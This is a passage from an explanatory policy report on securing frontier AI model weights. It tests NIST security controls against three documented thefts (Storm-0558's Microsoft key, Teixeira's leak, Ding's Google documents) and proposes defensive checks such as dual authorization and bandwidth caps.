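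A developer could combine a safety case with numbered controls. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes safety cases for training runs. These are structured arguments that use evidence to show that a risk is acceptably low. A developer could write one for its weights, naming the attacker, listing the ways that attacker might obtain a copy, and citing a numbered control for each. For a bribed administrator, the control would be AC-3(2), dual authorization, with "every export of weights" specified as the action it covers. An assessor could then test the control, and a specialist in state espionage could judge whether the developer had missed a route.

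## Thefts and breaches as tests of the controls

A safeguard can fail to protect model weights in three ways. The rules may not require it, an organization may neglect it even though the rules require it, or an attacker may defeat it even though it works as designed. Adding controls to a baseline fixes only the first problem. Three well-documented thefts involve all of these failures. The thieves took no model weights, and what they took was far smaller than a 2-terabyte file, so only some of the lessons apply.

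### A stolen signing key at Microsoft

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of senior US officials, including the Commerce Secretary and the ambassador to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of federal officials and private experts that studied major breaches, reported in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the group has ties to the Chinese government and broke into mailboxes at 22 organizations. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

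When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, a login system issues a token signed with a secret key. The email servers check the signature before letting the holder in. Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, so it could sign its own tokens. That key should have worked only for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail. But Microsoft had published its consumer and business keys in one list without properly updating the software that told them apart, and the email servers accepted either kind. With the key and this flaw, the group could open almost any mailbox on the service.

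Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced consumer keys by hand, but stopped replacing them altogether that year after the manual process contributed to a major outage. No automatic alert warned staff that a seven-year-old key still worked.

| What went wrong | Kind of failure |
|---|---|
| The 2016 key still worked in 2023 | Microsoft missed its own retirement date, and no baseline set one |
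| Email servers accepted the wrong kind of key | The catalogue had no specific control for checking tokens |
| Login checks did not stop the group | Beaten, because a forged token skips the login |
| Someone obtained the key | Unknown |

The Board's findings don't include the email service's FedRAMP level, but a higher level would probably not have prevented the theft. SC-12, the High baseline's control on key management, lets the provider set the rules, so a provider could require keys to be replaced every month or every ten years and comply either way. The Board concluded that federal compliance requirements "do not consistently require sound practices around key management or token issuance".

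NIST (2023) said its November 2023 additions to the catalogue addressed recent vulnerabilities in identity systems, and Federal News Network's report on them gave the email theft as background. The additions cover the points where Microsoft's system failed, but the new control, IA-13, is not in any of NIST's baselines, according to CSF Tools' *IA-13*.

In 2024 the Board asked NIST to add its technical recommendations to the catalogue and to keep the baselines focused on current threats. The next release, in 2025, left the baselines unchanged. NIST's *Protecting Tokens and Assertions* (2025), a draft published that December, gives agencies and cloud companies detailed advice on preventing token forgery and theft, but a company can meet the High baseline without following it.

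### Forged tokens and a weight store

A signing key fits in a few kilobytes, so a limit on outgoing data would not have stopped its theft. The Board found that Storm-0558 could have used the key on other cloud applications that trusted Microsoft's login system. If a developer's weight store trusts such a system, a thief with the signing key can pose as any researcher, and the store will decrypt the weights on request.

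Dual authorization could fail in the same way. Someone who can forge one employee's token can forge a second employee's too, and use it to approve their own export. The second approval therefore has to depend on something outside the login system, such as half of a split key on a separate device. AC-3(2) doesn't require this, so a developer could satisfy the control and still be vulnerable to a single stolen key.

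Other cloud companies already had better protection. Google records many of its tokens in a database when it issues them, so a forged token has no matching entry. AWS and Oracle give customers separate keys, which limits what one stolen key can open. These methods should be easier to apply to weights than to email, because a weight store has hundreds of users instead of hundreds of millions.

How Storm-0558 got the key is still unclear. Microsoft examined 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer, and had not settled on an answer when the Board finished its work. In September 2023 the company said publicly that the key had probably come from a crash dump, a file a computer saves when it fails. It soon realized it had no evidence that any such file contained the key, but did not correct the statement until March 2024.

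Microsoft suspects a connection with a 2021 intrusion, again without direct evidence. Storm-0558 had compromised the laptop of an engineer at a company that Microsoft then bought. Microsoft gave the engineer corporate credentials, and the group copied a token and replayed it to enter the corporate network as the engineer. A developer that buys a small AI company takes on the same risk, and ordinary staff screening would not detect it, because the engineer had done nothing wrong.

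A developer that stores weights could also find that it lacks the records to investigate a theft. The Board recommended that cloud companies log all access to signing keys and keep the logs for at least two years after a key expires, or ten years for some types of log. AU-11, the catalogue's control on keeping audit records, leaves the retention period blank. A developer should keep these records for as long as the model is worth stealing, because it may not suspect a theft until it sees a competitor's suspiciously similar product.

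Microsoft ended this access by cancelling the key. It could not have cancelled a copied model, and the State Department first noticed the intrusion on June 15, 31 days after the earliest access that Microsoft identified. That would have been long enough to copy the 2-terabyte model at a modest speed:

2 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 2.68 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 750 kilobytes per second

### An airman with a clearance

Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified information online that he had taken from a network he was cleared to use. The Air Force Inspector General concluded that he alone was responsible for the leak, but members of his unit "enabled" it by failing to supervise his access properly. They did not take proper action after at least four security incidents, according to CBS News' *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker...* His supervisors did not know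 about the posts. The Air National Guard took action against 15 people for dereliction of duty. Teixeira pleaded guilty in 2024.

The rules for this network were much stricter than those for Microsoft's consumer keys. They included CNSSI 1253 and the 2012 White House memorandum on monitoring users. The leak came before the Defense Department moved to the current edition of the instruction, so the unit probably worked under the 2014 edition. The newer edition would not have changed much, because the main failure was people not acting on what they saw.

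Government screening, which is more thorough than any private company's, did not stop Teixeira. The SL5 draft's disclosure forms and interviews will therefore probably give AI laboratories little protection against an employee who hides their intentions or whose intentions change after screening.

Several of CNSS's current controls against insiders take effect only after someone raises a concern. If a supervisor treats each incident as a minor lapse, the 30-minute limit for disabling a high-risk person's account (AC-2(13)) never starts running. Extra monitoring under SI-4(19) also depends on somebody deciding that a colleague is a risk.

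The same thing could easily happen in a laboratory. Suppose a storage administrator twice opens weight files unrelated to any assigned task, and the team, which depends on this person, accepts the administrator's explanation. A central office that receives every such report, including the trivial ones, would be more likely to notice the pattern than a manager who wants to keep the storage system running.

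Dual authorization has an advantage here because even the first attempt to export the weights needs a second person's approval, whether or not anyone suspects the requester. But a unit that overlooks four incidents might also approve requests without reading them. An auditor could test for this by having an employee submit an export request with an obviously false reason and seeing whether anyone rejects it.

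The comparison with weights has limits. A person can memorize, retype or photograph a classified report, so even perfect control of files would not stop every leak. Nobody can do that with a trillion parameters. Written as text, with two characters for each byte and 3,000 characters on a page, the model would take up more than a billion sheets:

4 × 10¹² characters ÷ 3,000 characters per page ≈ 1.3 × 10⁹ pages

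Restrictions on printing, notes and phones therefore do little to protect the weights themselves. Restricting removable drives helps far more, because at 500 megabytes per second an insider could copy the whole model onto one in a little over an hour and carry it out in a pocket. Under MP-7 (media use), which is in the High baseline, an organization can ban such drives, and disabling the ports makes the ban much harder to ignore.

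### An engineer at Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, stole more than 2,000 pages about the company's AI accelerators and data centres. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says he uploaded them from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's Tensor Processing Unit accelerators, its GPU systems, a custom network card and the software that combines thousands of chips into one supercomputer.

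During those months Ding was also discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and was founding a second Chinese company. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

A jury in San Francisco convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that he upheld the trade secret counts, each of which carries up to ten years in prison. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer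 Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

No federal baseline required Google to protect these documents, because they belonged to a private company and described its own equipment. Google had its own safeguards, but Ding got past them for eleven months. The ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. RAND puts industrial spies in its third class of attacker, OC3, two classes below the most capable states.

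The High baseline may not have stopped him. The Justice Department says he abused "privileged access", so access enforcement (AC-3) might well have let him open the files. SC-7(5) blocks traffic that the organization has not allowed, but Google's engineers presumably have good reasons to use Google Cloud, and a rule that allows the service may not distinguish a company account from a personal one. AC-20, on the use of outside systems, would let a developer prohibit personal accounts, but a written prohibition doesn't block uploads.

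SC-7(10), which the High baseline omits, would have been more useful if the company had chosen the right test. For example, a tester could try to send a dummy design document to a personal account on each cloud service that staff use at work. A team that tested only for connections to unknown servers would miss the route Ding took.

Checks on departing staff would have come too late, because the files had left Google's control months before Ding resigned. He moved them from his cloud account to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before his resignation. The SL5 draft limits second jobs, which were the warning sign in this case, but those limits depend partly on employees disclosing the jobs.

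The same method could work for weights if the thief were patient. Spread over the eleven months of Ding's uploads, the 2-terabyte model comes to about 6 gigabytes a day:

2,000 gigabytes ÷ 335 days ≈ 6 gigabytes per day

That amount is well below the daily alert limit in the High baseline example, but it would stand out for someone who normally uploads documents. If Ding's pages averaged 1 megabyte each, which is a high estimate, he needed to transfer only about 6 megabytes a day.

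### Small secrets and a large file

The difference in size explains which defences would have worked in these cases. The sizes of the stolen items in this table are rough assumptions of 2 kilobytes for the key, 100 kilobytes for each email and 1 megabyte for each of Ding's pages. The last column applies the lower of the two bandwidth caps considered for the SL5 draft, 10 kilobytes per second.

| Item | Approximate size | Share of the 2-terabyte model | Time to leave under the cap |
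|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's signing key | 2 kilobytes | 0.0000001% | 0.2 seconds |
| State Department emails | 6 gigabytes | 0.3% | 7 days |
| Ding's documents | 2 gigabytes | 0.1% | 2.3 days |
| Model weights | 2 terabytes | 100% | 6.3 years |

The cap would therefore have failed in Storm-0558 and Ding, the two cases where the sizes can be estimated, but it is still worth using because it is one of the best protections for weights. Developers also need to protect smaller secrets. An intruder could use a stolen key to raise a cap that only software enforces, and documents like Ding's might help an attacker find weaknesses in the accelerators that run the model.

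### Required controls in practice

The email theft also allows a comparison between two agencies under the same federal rules. The State Department had bought a premium Microsoft licence that included a log of every mailbox access. Its analysts used the log to write a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that raised an alert when an application behaved unusually. The rule had produced false alarms before, and the activity it flagged this time could have been normal, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft the next day.

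The Commerce Department did not have that licence. It learned of the theft from Microsoft a week after State's discovery, and could not itself examine the earlier activity because Microsoft had never collected the detailed logs. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, few if any of the other victims had bought the premium logs, and few organizations with those logs analysed them in detail.

Every NIST security baseline requires audit logging (AU-2) and the review of audit records (AU-6). Both departments could have had those controls on paper, since each organization chooses which events to log and what to look for. Counting implemented controls would therefore have missed the important difference between them. An assessor checking the protection of model weights should ask to see the alert that fires when someone reads the whole model, and then trigger it.

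The people who approve services also have trouble telling how well a control works. The Board recommended that FedRAMP re-examine old authorizations periodically and hold special reviews after especially serious events. It also wanted the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to check every year which identity protections the major cloud companies used and to publish the results, naming any company that refused to answer. These results would be much better evidence than a certificate because they would show whether a company was running a specific safeguard.

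### The limits of three cases

These cases cannot show how often baselines fail, because they include only the small group of thefts that someone detected, investigated and described in public. If a laboratory stopped 99 attempts and missed one, outsiders would probably hear only about the one, which makes controls look weaker than they are. Undetected thefts have the opposite effect. Storm-0558, for example, might have gone on reading email for months if the State Department had not paid for its logs.

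The mix of cases is not representative either. Two of the three thieves were insiders, but insider cases leave better court records because prosecutors can put an employee on trial much more easily than a hacker in another country.

The cases also do not show that any particular control would have protected a model, but they make some failures more believable, including a seven-year-old key that nobody retired and four incidents that colleagues did not act on. A developer can check for such failures within a week by listing every key that can open its weight store, along with the key's age, and every security report about the store's administrators.
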